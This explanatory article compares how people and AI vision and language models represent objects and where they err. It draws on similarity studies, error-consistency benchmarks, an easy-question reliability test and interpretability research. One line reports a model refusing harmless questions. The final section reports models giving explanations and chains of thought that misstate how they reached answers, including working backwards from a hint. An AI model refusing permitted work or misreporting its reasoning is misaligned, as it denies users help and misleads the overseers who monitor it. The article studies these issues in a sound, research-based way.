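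The gap is smaller for models that have also learned from a lot of text. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that accepts images and text, agreed with people on about 61% of coarse triplets. This was slightly more than the best unmodified vision model and about as often as people agreed with each other. The 36% figure therefore doesn't show that AI systems in general group things in ways foreign to us.

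But agreement still varies a great deal with the task. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared human judgements with those of recent embedding models, which turn texts and images into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Agreement was moderate overall. Among models that handle both text and images, it depended much more on the type of task than on the model. A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict how similar its representations are to people's. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 language models and found that similarity to people and benchmark performance sometimes diverged.

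### Training models on human similarities

If models are fragile because they represent the world differently from people, making their representations more like people's should make them more robust. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with a method they call AligNet.

The researchers needed far more judgements than people had supplied, so they first made a "teacher" model that could imitate people. They started with SigLIP, a strong image model, and fitted a transformation of its representation, x′ = Wx + b, to the human odd-one-out choices. Here x is SigLIP's list of numbers for a picture, and W and b are the same for every picture. The fit also took into account how uncertain people were about each triplet. The teacher's agreement with people on the original task rose from 44% to 62%. The maximum possible is about 67%, because people disagree with each other.

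The team then used the adjusted teacher to sort the roughly 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability that the teacher assigned to each possible answer. They trained other models, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities, penalizing large departures from their original weights.

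After this training, all the student models matched the human majority on 66% to 69% of coarse triplets. People matched each other less often than that, which is possible because a majority's answers are less erratic than one person's. The models' representations of the lizards moved closer to those of other animals and away from those of the plants.

The students also did better on tasks that didn't involve judging similarity. The training improved results on all four BREEDS tests, in which a model might learn the category "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise other breeds as dogs. Every student also became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify and people find easier.

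The training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. The researchers used the time people took over a triplet as a sign of how unsure they were. Before the training, the models' uncertainty on coarse triplets had little or no correlation with these times (−0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards the correlations were about 0.5. This result may matter more to people trying to foresee mistakes, because a model that is uncertain where people are should be easier to supervise, although the researchers did not ask anyone to predict the models' errors.

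### Whether divergence causes fragility

We would expect these gains if representations that differ from people's cause failures under distribution shift. But besides making the students more like people, AligNet gave them millions of extra training comparisons and passed on some of what the teacher had learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures. Either could make a model more robust even if human judgements contributed nothing.

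Muttenthaler and colleagues partly separated these explanations by repeating the procedure with a teacher that they had not fitted to human choices. The students still showed most of the improvement in learning categories from a single example of each. The human-fitted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and data set, so fitting to human choices helped, but it accounted for only a small part of the gain.

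Human judgements may matter more for shifted data. The original teacher improved on the BREEDS tests after training on triplets from a copy of itself that had been adjusted using human judgements. It probably didn't learn new facts about images from its own copy, so the human adjustment may explain the improvement, though the extra training might also have helped.

Training on human judgements doesn't always make a model better. When the team trained student models directly on the human choices, without a teacher model, they were usually less accurate at learning from one example than the unmodified model, probably because they fitted the small set of pictures too closely. E, Du and colleagues had more success in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026). They turned human choices into written reasons and used these to train models that handle images and text. The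 models became more consistent with people and stayed competitive on standard benchmarks.

AligNet is therefore good evidence that neglecting broad categories, one way models diverge from people, contributes to some failures, but it is much weaker evidence that divergence explains most failures. Some divergence may be useful, since a model that reads X-rays better than a radiologist presumably encodes something the radiologist misses.

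### Evidence that representations converge

Other experiments have found that human and machine representations have much in common. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They recovered 66 easily interpreted dimensions for each model, including one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. The models' spaces strongly resembled the human one, and also matched activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Both models are primitive by current standards, so human-like object categories don't seem to require a very advanced system.

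In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that many image networks share. They took more than 200,000 dimensions from dozens of networks and measured how well they could predict each one from other networks' activity, and from brain scans of eight people looking at the same 872 photographs. The dimensions that networks shared with each other also tended to be the ones they shared with the brain, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.68. In later layers, these shared dimensions grouped pictures into categories such as people, animals, food and sports.

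However, only a small minority of dimensions were common, and most were peculiar to one network, even among 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions, its overall similarity to the brain rose slightly on average. A high similarity score can therefore come from a handful of dimensions and reveal almost nothing about the rest. The peculiar dimensions tend to account for little of a network's activity, though, and Chen and Bonner didn't test how much those dimensions affect its outputs.

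Some researchers expect human and machine representations to have more in common over time. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a single model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. If human representations are close to that model, AI systems should become less surprising as they improve.

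One of the main pieces of evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is a count of shared neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others that an image model encoded as most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model encoded as most similar to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. More capable language models shared more neighbours with image models.

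Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some other measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure of the overall arrangement of items, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The team concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but found little evidence that the whole arrangement converges.

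Others disagree about how much this rules out. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items into a single tree using the shortest possible links. As models became more capable, their trees had more links in common, though the lengths of the links matched much less closely. The convergence therefore extends beyond immediate neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction itself can remove the trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question.

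*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes the criticism most relevant to rare failures. In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, two models may pick the same nearest neighbour for a car only because the set contains almost no other cars. Among millions, an image model might pick a car in the same pose, and a language model a caption about the same make of car. One pair of models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pictures, but only 0.8% with 15 million. Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test, so models can score low and still have something in common. These models still agreed on broad categories, but organised the things within a category differently.

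Most of this debate is about whether machines resemble each other. Even if they do, people could differ from all of them. Models that encode a question alike may also work out the answer differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between models averaged 0.88 in the layers before a correct answer could be told from a wrong one, and 0.27 in later layers. On science questions and questions about common misconceptions, the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. Mathematics showed the reverse pattern. These figures may be unreliable because they use a measure that Gröger and colleagues criticised, and untrained networks scored higher on it than trained ones.

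### How average agreement can hide local divergence

The evidence for convergence is compatible with the evidence for divergence. Suppose a network encodes 1,844 of the 1,854 objects exactly as people do and badly misplaces the other ten. Only 1.6% of random triplets include any of those ten, so the network's agreement with people would fall by at most 1.6 percentage points. A researcher would call this an excellent match, but someone whose photographs mostly showed those ten objects would find the network's judgments hard to understand.

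The choice of pictures can also hide differences. Most of these studies rely on human choices about one ordinary picture of each object. Two representations that agree on all of those pictures can still disagree about an unusual one, such as a cow on a beach, just as two classifiers with the same test score can. Many serious mistakes also depend on distinctions within a category, such as between benign and malignant skin lesions, and agreement on broad categories is weak evidence of agreement on those distinctions.

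An AI system that sorts nearly everything as people do may surprise them more than one that sorts everything oddly. People would soon stop expecting the odd system to behave like a person, but each time the other system sorts something as they would, they have another reason to assume that it will do so again.

### When mismatched categories matter

Researchers use the term *concept alignment* for the goal of giving people and machines matching categories. A mismatch can mislead the machine. For example, a household robot might learn which letters its owner wants to keep by watching her sort the post. She keeps the ones that still need an answer, and these mostly come in white envelopes. If the robot encodes letters only by size and colour, it will infer that she wants to keep white envelopes. More examples won't correct this, because the robot has no category for letters that need an answer.

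A mismatch can also mislead people who try to predict the machine's mistakes. When the network divides one of their categories into several groups, the error rate they observe for that category is an average over those groups. The rate therefore changes with the mix of inputs, just as GPT-4o's accuracy changed with a user's mix of questions.

Suppose a wildlife camera uses a network to detect animals, and the network partly confuses animals with wire mesh. It gives a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes without mesh and 60% of empty scenes with it. If mesh appears in 2% of the empty scenes in the test, the false alarm rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 2.2%. In a zoo where half of the empty scenes include mesh, it is 30.5%. A person who thinks only in terms of "empty scenes" would still expect about 2.2% at the zoo, however many empty scenes she had tested under the original conditions.

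The mismatch would be harmless if the network made mistakes at the same rate with and without mesh, because any mix of the two would then give the same error rate. So a strange representation makes failures hard to predict only if it divides a human category into parts with different error rates and people don't know which part they are dealing with.

In this example the remedy is simple, because people have a word for mesh and can record errors involving it separately once somebody suspects it is the cause. The problem is much harder to fix if the network's group depends on a combination of textures that nobody has named or can easily see. Training the network on human similarity judgements could remove some of these groups, but only where those judgements cover the distinction that matters.

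## Experiments that compare human and machine errors

Similarity judgements show how a system groups things, but people who rely on it need to know which cases it will get wrong. Comparing a model's mistakes with people's on the same items indicates how well a person could predict the model's failures from which items she would find hard herself.

### Measuring shared errors

Two test-takers who are usually right will agree on most items, even if they reach their answers in completely different ways. A useful measure therefore has to subtract the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed one in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) and named it *error consistency*. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

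κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two decision-makers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Kappa is 1 if they err on exactly the same items, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if their errors overlap less than that.

Suppose a radiologist and a program read the same 1,000 scans, and each gets 900 right. Both are wrong on 40 scans, and each is wrong alone on another 60. That leaves 840 scans that both get right, so their observed agreement is (840 + 40)/1,000, or 0.88. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scans and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

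Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive interpretation of this number in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two decision-makers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results one would have to copy from the other, while working independently on the rest, to produce the same overlap. In this example, the overlap is the same as if the program had copied a third of the radiologist's results. The program errs on 40% of the scans she gets wrong, compared with 10% of all scans. Her difficulties therefore give her some warning of where it will fail, but 60 of its 100 errors are on scans she reads correctly.

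A low kappa is harder to interpret when one decision-maker is more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 70% of the items right and a model gets 95%. Even if the person misses every item that the model misses, they agree on only 75% of the items. They would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa can't exceed 0.22. If the model made no errors, kappa would be 0 for any person who made some. A model can therefore look less human just because it has become more accurate. Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy.

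Estimating kappa precisely also takes a lot of data. With 400 items, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed results for 52 vision models, they confirmed that people's errors resembled other people's more than models' errors did. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it, so they could not tell which model was the most human-like.

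### Errors on distorted pictures

Those results came from *model-vs-human*, a 2021 benchmark that became the usual test of error consistency in vision. It contains 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted visual processing. They then chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". Even people differed a good deal in which pictures they got wrong, with an average error consistency of 0.43 between them.

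Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, made a model's errors much more like people's just by blurring the pictures. OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, had an error consistency with people of 0.28 on the original pictures and 0.37 on blurred ones. Its distance from the human average shrank from 0.15 to 0.06. The most human-like model until then, Imagen, had scored 0.31, so blurring halved the smallest gap reported. Imagen shrinks its input pictures before processing them, which also removes fine detail, and Wolff and colleagues think this explains most of its earlier success.

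The blurred model also relied more on shape, as people do. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. When the original model named one of the two objects, it chose the one with the matching shape 60% of the time. The blurred model did so 96% of the time, the same as people.

Blurring lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is also the average for people. The model's errors must have fallen more often on the pictures that people missed, because adding errors at random would have lowered kappa instead of raising it. The matching accuracies alone therefore can't explain the rise.

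This is probably because the model normally receives detail that people don't. The eye's optics and early visual processing filter out fine detail, especially in a brief glance. When the team used a filter based on measurements of human vision instead of an ordinary blur, error consistency was almost as high, at 0.365. Unlike AligNet, which made models more human-like by retraining them, blurring left the model's weights unchanged, so part of the difference in errors comes from the input rather than from what the model has learned.

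This finding applies to quick glances. When people can look for longer, they make few errors, and more of those errors come from lapses of attention, so error consistency becomes difficult to measure. The finding may not apply to a radiologist who studies a scan for several minutes. A developer would also rarely give up six points of accuracy to make a model's errors more familiar.

How closely a model's errors resemble people's also depends on how difficult the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) regrouped most of the same benchmark by how much each distortion reduced people's accuracy, and compared 31 models. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers, a newer design, did. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and for some kinds of blur and noise the convolutional networks' error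 consistency with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on both pictures and text made comparatively human-like errors under both conditions, but none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

A convolutional network can make much the same errors as people on slightly degraded pictures but very different errors on heavily degraded ones, so a tester who used only slightly degraded pictures could badly misjudge how it errs on the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves several cues intact, so a network that relies on texture can still give the same answers as a person who relies on shape. The two strategies produce different answers only when the distortion removes one of the cues.

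The team also measured how often two decision-makers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Under mild distortion, several models came close to the human level. Some pictures seem to mislead people and machines in the same way. Under reduced contrast, however, people and models could fail on the same pictures but give different wrong answers.

### More accurate without being more human

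Blur and noise are common in pictures on the web, so recent models have probably seen them in training. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that were unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds a picture from tiles of other pictures with similar colours, another scatters small patches of other pictures over it, and a third changes its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each picture.

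The best model was right 67.5% of the time on average across the six distortions, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. On the checkerboard pictures, the best model scored 98.6% and the best person 63.4%. The best person still did slightly better than the best model on the tiled pictures, with 58.0% against 53.6%. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of distorted picture.

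The models' errors had not become more like people's. Their error consistency with people, measured by kappa, reached about 0.45 at most, in line with earlier results for older models. Unequal accuracy explains some of this low consistency but probably not all, since a model with 67.5% accuracy and a person with 47% could still have a kappa as high as 0.60.

The strongest version of the scattered patches hid about 92% of the object on average, yet some models could still name it. Li and colleagues think these models used the remaining background. They regard the overall result as reassuring, because a model that draws on many cues doesn't fail whenever one is disrupted. But background cues can also mislead a model, as they did the cow classifier. People who have seen the model beat them at a difficult test are unlikely to expect such a mistake.

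Models can also stop making visible mistakes while still working differently from people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared models from 2017 to 2025 at describing 200 pictures, half of them film scenes with complicated social interactions. The early models' descriptions of these scenes were much worse than even the poorest human ones. Recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, wrote descriptions about as good as the best human ones and had almost stopped missing objects, misidentifying them or making them up.

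The researchers then covered about a third of each picture at a time and measured how much the descriptions changed. Occasionally, a different part mattered most for a model's description than for people's. In those cases, a correct description is weaker evidence that the model would still be right if the scene changed slightly.

### Tasks that people find easy

Models have recently done far worse than people on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of 85 questions in 17 tasks, such as counting the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models tested, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the tasks. Newer models have appeared since. A user would notice a weakness this severe after a few tries, but the failures of a model that nearly always succeeds are much harder to foresee.

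Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied failures of that kind in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures how consistently models handle questions that look easy. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

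The team built the test in three stages:

1. They wrote questions that each tested a single skill, needed no expertise and would make a model's failure seem absurd. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries.
2. They wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names, order or layout but keeping the task and its difficulty. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail.
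3. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the team kept those that at least three got right. After removing ambiguous questions and one variant from each remaining set, they had 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in all.

They then ran 18 models six times on every prompt. From the results, they estimated each model's chance of getting all 16 answers right if it were run four times on each of a family's four prompts. Even one error in the 24 runs on a family lowers that estimate from 100% to 33%, because only a third of the ways to choose four of a prompt's six runs leave out the run with the error.

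| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

These models could solve at least one prompt in nearly every family, but most were much less likely to solve all four prompts every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be correct. About 4 points of the larger gap came from Opus refusing to answer harmless questions, which counts as a failure on the test.

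A system that is right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁶ = 85% chance of getting 16 independent tries right. At GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%, that chance would be 70%. The table's figure of 92.4% is higher because the model's tries were not independent. It failed a few prompts almost every time and solved the others almost every time. Someone who asked it 16 unrelated questions of this kind, once each, might get all right answers only about 70% of the time.

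### Failures that repeat but do not spread

Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to check the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of prompts correctly at least once in four tries, hardly more than its score with one try. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes the same problem in a different visual task, in which models had to click on items and repeated 64% to 83% of their errors on a second attempt.

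The errors often recurred on the same prompt but rarely spread to its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families. That figure would have been about 94% if the model had always failed whole families together, and 77.4% if its failures on the four prompts in a family had been independent. When one of the 12 best models made any errors in a family, they were usually all on the same prompt.

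People who see one mistake in calculus usually expect more mistakes in calculus. That inference would be unreliable here, because a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture may count them correctly in three very similar ones. Different models often failed on the same prompt, however, so the failures were not random. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, but failed the other three prompts only 11 times in total. The reviewers had checked that all four were unambiguous and required the same reasoning. Something about that one prompt evidently made it harder for models from several companies, although the people who wrote and checked it intended it to be no harder than the rest.

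The argument about unpredictable failures depends on this kind of pattern, in which the errors have causes that many models share, but a person who compares the prompts may see no relevant difference. A closer look at the failed prompts might still reveal one. For example, objects that partly hide each other played a role in about 16% of the failures, and people can learn to watch for that.

### Different things are difficult for people and models

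Kelly and colleagues also ranked 19 skills by people's accuracy and by models' accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the orders were exactly reversed. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Two of the easiest skills for people, counting objects and reading text in pictures, were among the models' weakest.

The relation between what people find hard and where a model errs is called *difficulty concordance*, and researchers have also studied it in earlier language models. When the correlation is negative, people who check the skills they find hard will tend to check the wrong ones. If they know about the reversal, they can check the skills they find easy instead. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a rule such as "check anything that involves counting objects in a picture" would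 catch many of them. The failures are therefore fairly predictable at the level of skills, but much less so at the level of single prompts.

Human agreement didn't predict model accuracy on single prompts either. Models were right on 89% of the questions that all four people had answered correctly and 93% of those that one person had missed. This comparison covers a narrow range of human agreement, though, because the team had already removed every question that two or more people got wrong.

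More reasoning before answering helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more with mathematics and rule-following than with vision. When the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and rule-following families with 16 right answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while the share for vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Many of the model's mathematical errors at low effort were therefore slips that more reasoning could prevent, but most of its visual errors were not.

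Many wrong answers were also hard to recognise. The AI model that classified the errors labelled about 40% of them as off by one or wrong in a single element. A second model put this at 32%. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody measured how often the models did this when they were right, so it is unclear how useful these doubts are as a warning.

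### What limits the comparison

The team chose prompts that made models fail, so the prompts are a poor sample of everyday questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% on this test is therefore not an estimate of how often it gets ordinary simple questions wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the team didn't choose the prompts for those models' particular errors. But these newer models may share weaknesses with the earlier models that the team used to choose the prompts.

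The correlation of −0.64 needs even more caution, because people and models answered different sets of questions. The human figures cover all 315 questions the team wrote, including those it later dropped because too many people got them wrong. The model figures cover only the 136 it kept. The five models used in writing the questions did show the same broad order on all 315. But the way the team chose questions may have produced some of the reversal. Recent models are very good at arithmetic and handling text, so a writer may have needed a fiddly question to make one fail, and people also tend to get fiddly questions wrong. By contrast, a picture with a few overlapping objects might have been enough to make a model miscount.

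The test also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. On the 136 original questions in the final test, a person working alone was right 90.8% of the time. The 12 best models all scored higher on a single try, even though the team had selected prompts that make models fail and questions that most people get right. Nobody asked the same person to answer a family's four prompts four times each, so it is unknown how many people would get all 16 answers right.

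People also made some mistakes that critics usually associate with AI. When they were asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Models also sometimes accepted a false premise, or gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle after the writers had changed an important detail.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found more extensive similarities in everyday reasoning about cause and effect. Changing one word in a problem, so that a different answer became correct, produced similar failures in people and language models. For people as much as for models, getting one problem right did not guarantee getting another right that seemed to need the same knowledge. People, like models, might therefore get one question in a Humanity's First Exam family wrong and others in that family right, but the exam's team tested people only on the original questions.

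Errors that a model shares with people are easier to foresee but harder for a human checker to catch. In the example of the radiologist and the program, both were wrong on 40 of the 1,000 scans, so comparing their readings would not expose those errors. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 10 scans. If the program had erred on exactly the 100 scans that the radiologist got wrong, her check would have caught none of its errors.

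## Studies of what happens inside models

Comparing errors shows where a model has already failed. Following its internal steps might also show why it failed, and therefore where it will fail next. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers use a network's weights and activity to work out which steps lead from an input to an output. They can now read some of these steps, so networks are no longer entirely opaque. But this helps them foresee a failure only if they can read the relevant steps before it happens.

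### How researchers find features and circuits

An obvious first step is to record what makes each neuron active. The results are often confusing because the same neuron responds to several unrelated *features*, which are properties of the input that the network encodes, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

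Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard model. The activity of a layer is a list of numbers, h, which is a sum of feature directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f₁ is how strongly the first feature is present, and w₁ is its direction, a list of numbers as long as h. If every direction has length 1, multiplying h by w₁ position by position and adding up the results gives f₁ plus interference from the other features. The second feature, for example, adds f₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At right angles the cosine is 0, so there is no interference. But a layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, so if it represents more features than that, some must interfere with each other. If two features' directions are 48° apart and only one of the features is present, at a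 strength of 1, the other will seem to be present at a strength of 0.67. Networks can work despite this interference because most features are absent from most inputs.

Researchers therefore look for directions rather than neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024:

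1. They trained a *replacement model* to imitate the original's neurons using 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time.
2. They labelled features by reading the texts that made each one active.
3. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. They dropped the weak influences and grouped similar features by hand. The result was a diagram of a *circuit*, the set of parts that together produce a particular behaviour.
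4. They suppressed or activated some of the features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the diagram implied.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, it produced "Sacramento". They needed this check because the diagram describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original.

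### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they traced only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also did not explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on, and instead copied those selections from the original model. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

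A circuit found for one prompt helps predict what a model will do on another only if the model uses much the same circuit for both. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five small language models and six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they identified the circuit as the 10% of neurons that contributed most to the answer. In the median case, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half the examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Knowing which neurons a model used for one sum is therefore little help in predicting which it will use for another.

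Larger components, such as whole blocks of neurons, did recur. With one method of finding circuits, the recurring components made up 89% of a typical circuit. But these components were not specific to the task. Disabling the circuit for a task reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks did. A second method found quite different circuits. Of the components that either method found for a task, only 23% were in both circuits. Circuits built from features might do better, but Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that they have the same problems.

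In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features. Versions whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A researcher could therefore have a list of features with convincing labels and good scores that reveals little about how the network works.

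Researchers disagree about how hard neural networks are to understand. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in October 2026 that networks are easier to understand than his field had assumed. One of his examples is a neuron in an old image classifier that responds to both cars and cats. He contends that it responds to a V shape found in both, whereas researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of hopeless complexity. If he is right, the neuron responds to a simple category that people don't normally use. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood by anyone. Any such percentage depends on what one counts, but nobody in the dispute claims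 to understand a leading model in full.

Researchers can fully explain very small models. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, verified every part of a network that adds whole numbers, including how it handles rare cases, and it has no known way to fail. Neural networks therefore aren't inherently opaque. But the two best-known teams in the field no longer mainly aim to explain large models fully. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the Anthropic team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

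### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of whether a model describes its own method accurately, because people know exactly how they would add. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, applying a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

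The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and to calculate through adjustments to its weights that made correct answers more likely, so its explanations did not have to match its methods.

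The two methods can go wrong on different sums. Suppose the model worked exactly as in this simplified account. If its rough estimate were 89 instead of 92, it would choose 85, the closest number ending in 5. A person who forgot to carry the 1 would also get 85. But 32 + 54 involves no carrying, so a person using the school method couldn't make that mistake, while the model would still choose 76 instead of 86 if its rough estimate were 80. Somebody who believed the model's explanation might check only sums that involve carrying and miss this error.

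The trace also showed the model using the same feature for tasks that a person would consider unrelated. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal began in 1960, so the year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for one that adds two 9s, the model predicted 1998. A fault in that feature could therefore cause errors in both references and arithmetic, and a user who found wrong dates in a bibliography would be unlikely to think of testing the model's addition.

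Sometimes knowing the order in which a model works is enough to identify a context in which it fails, without a full description of its circuits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes language models' difficulty with adding several numbers, or very large ones, to their writing from left to right. Carrying works from right to left, so a model has to write the first digit before it has worked out the later digits that might change it. The best current models are much better at arithmetic.

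A model's explanation of how it solved a problem can be wrong, like any of its other outputs, though it may still teach the user a valid way to solve the problem. People also misreport how they add numbers, but a listener can guess their method from her own experience of adding. That experience is a poor guide to a model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

### Written reasoning

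Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, unlike an explanation it writes afterward, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Many developers therefore monitor this reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, for signs of mistakes or misconduct.

A model's written reasoning matches its internal process better in some cases than in others. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found active features for the square root of 64, just as the written steps suggested. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and filled in steps that led to the suggested answer. A reader who saw only the text could easily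 find all three explanations equally convincing.

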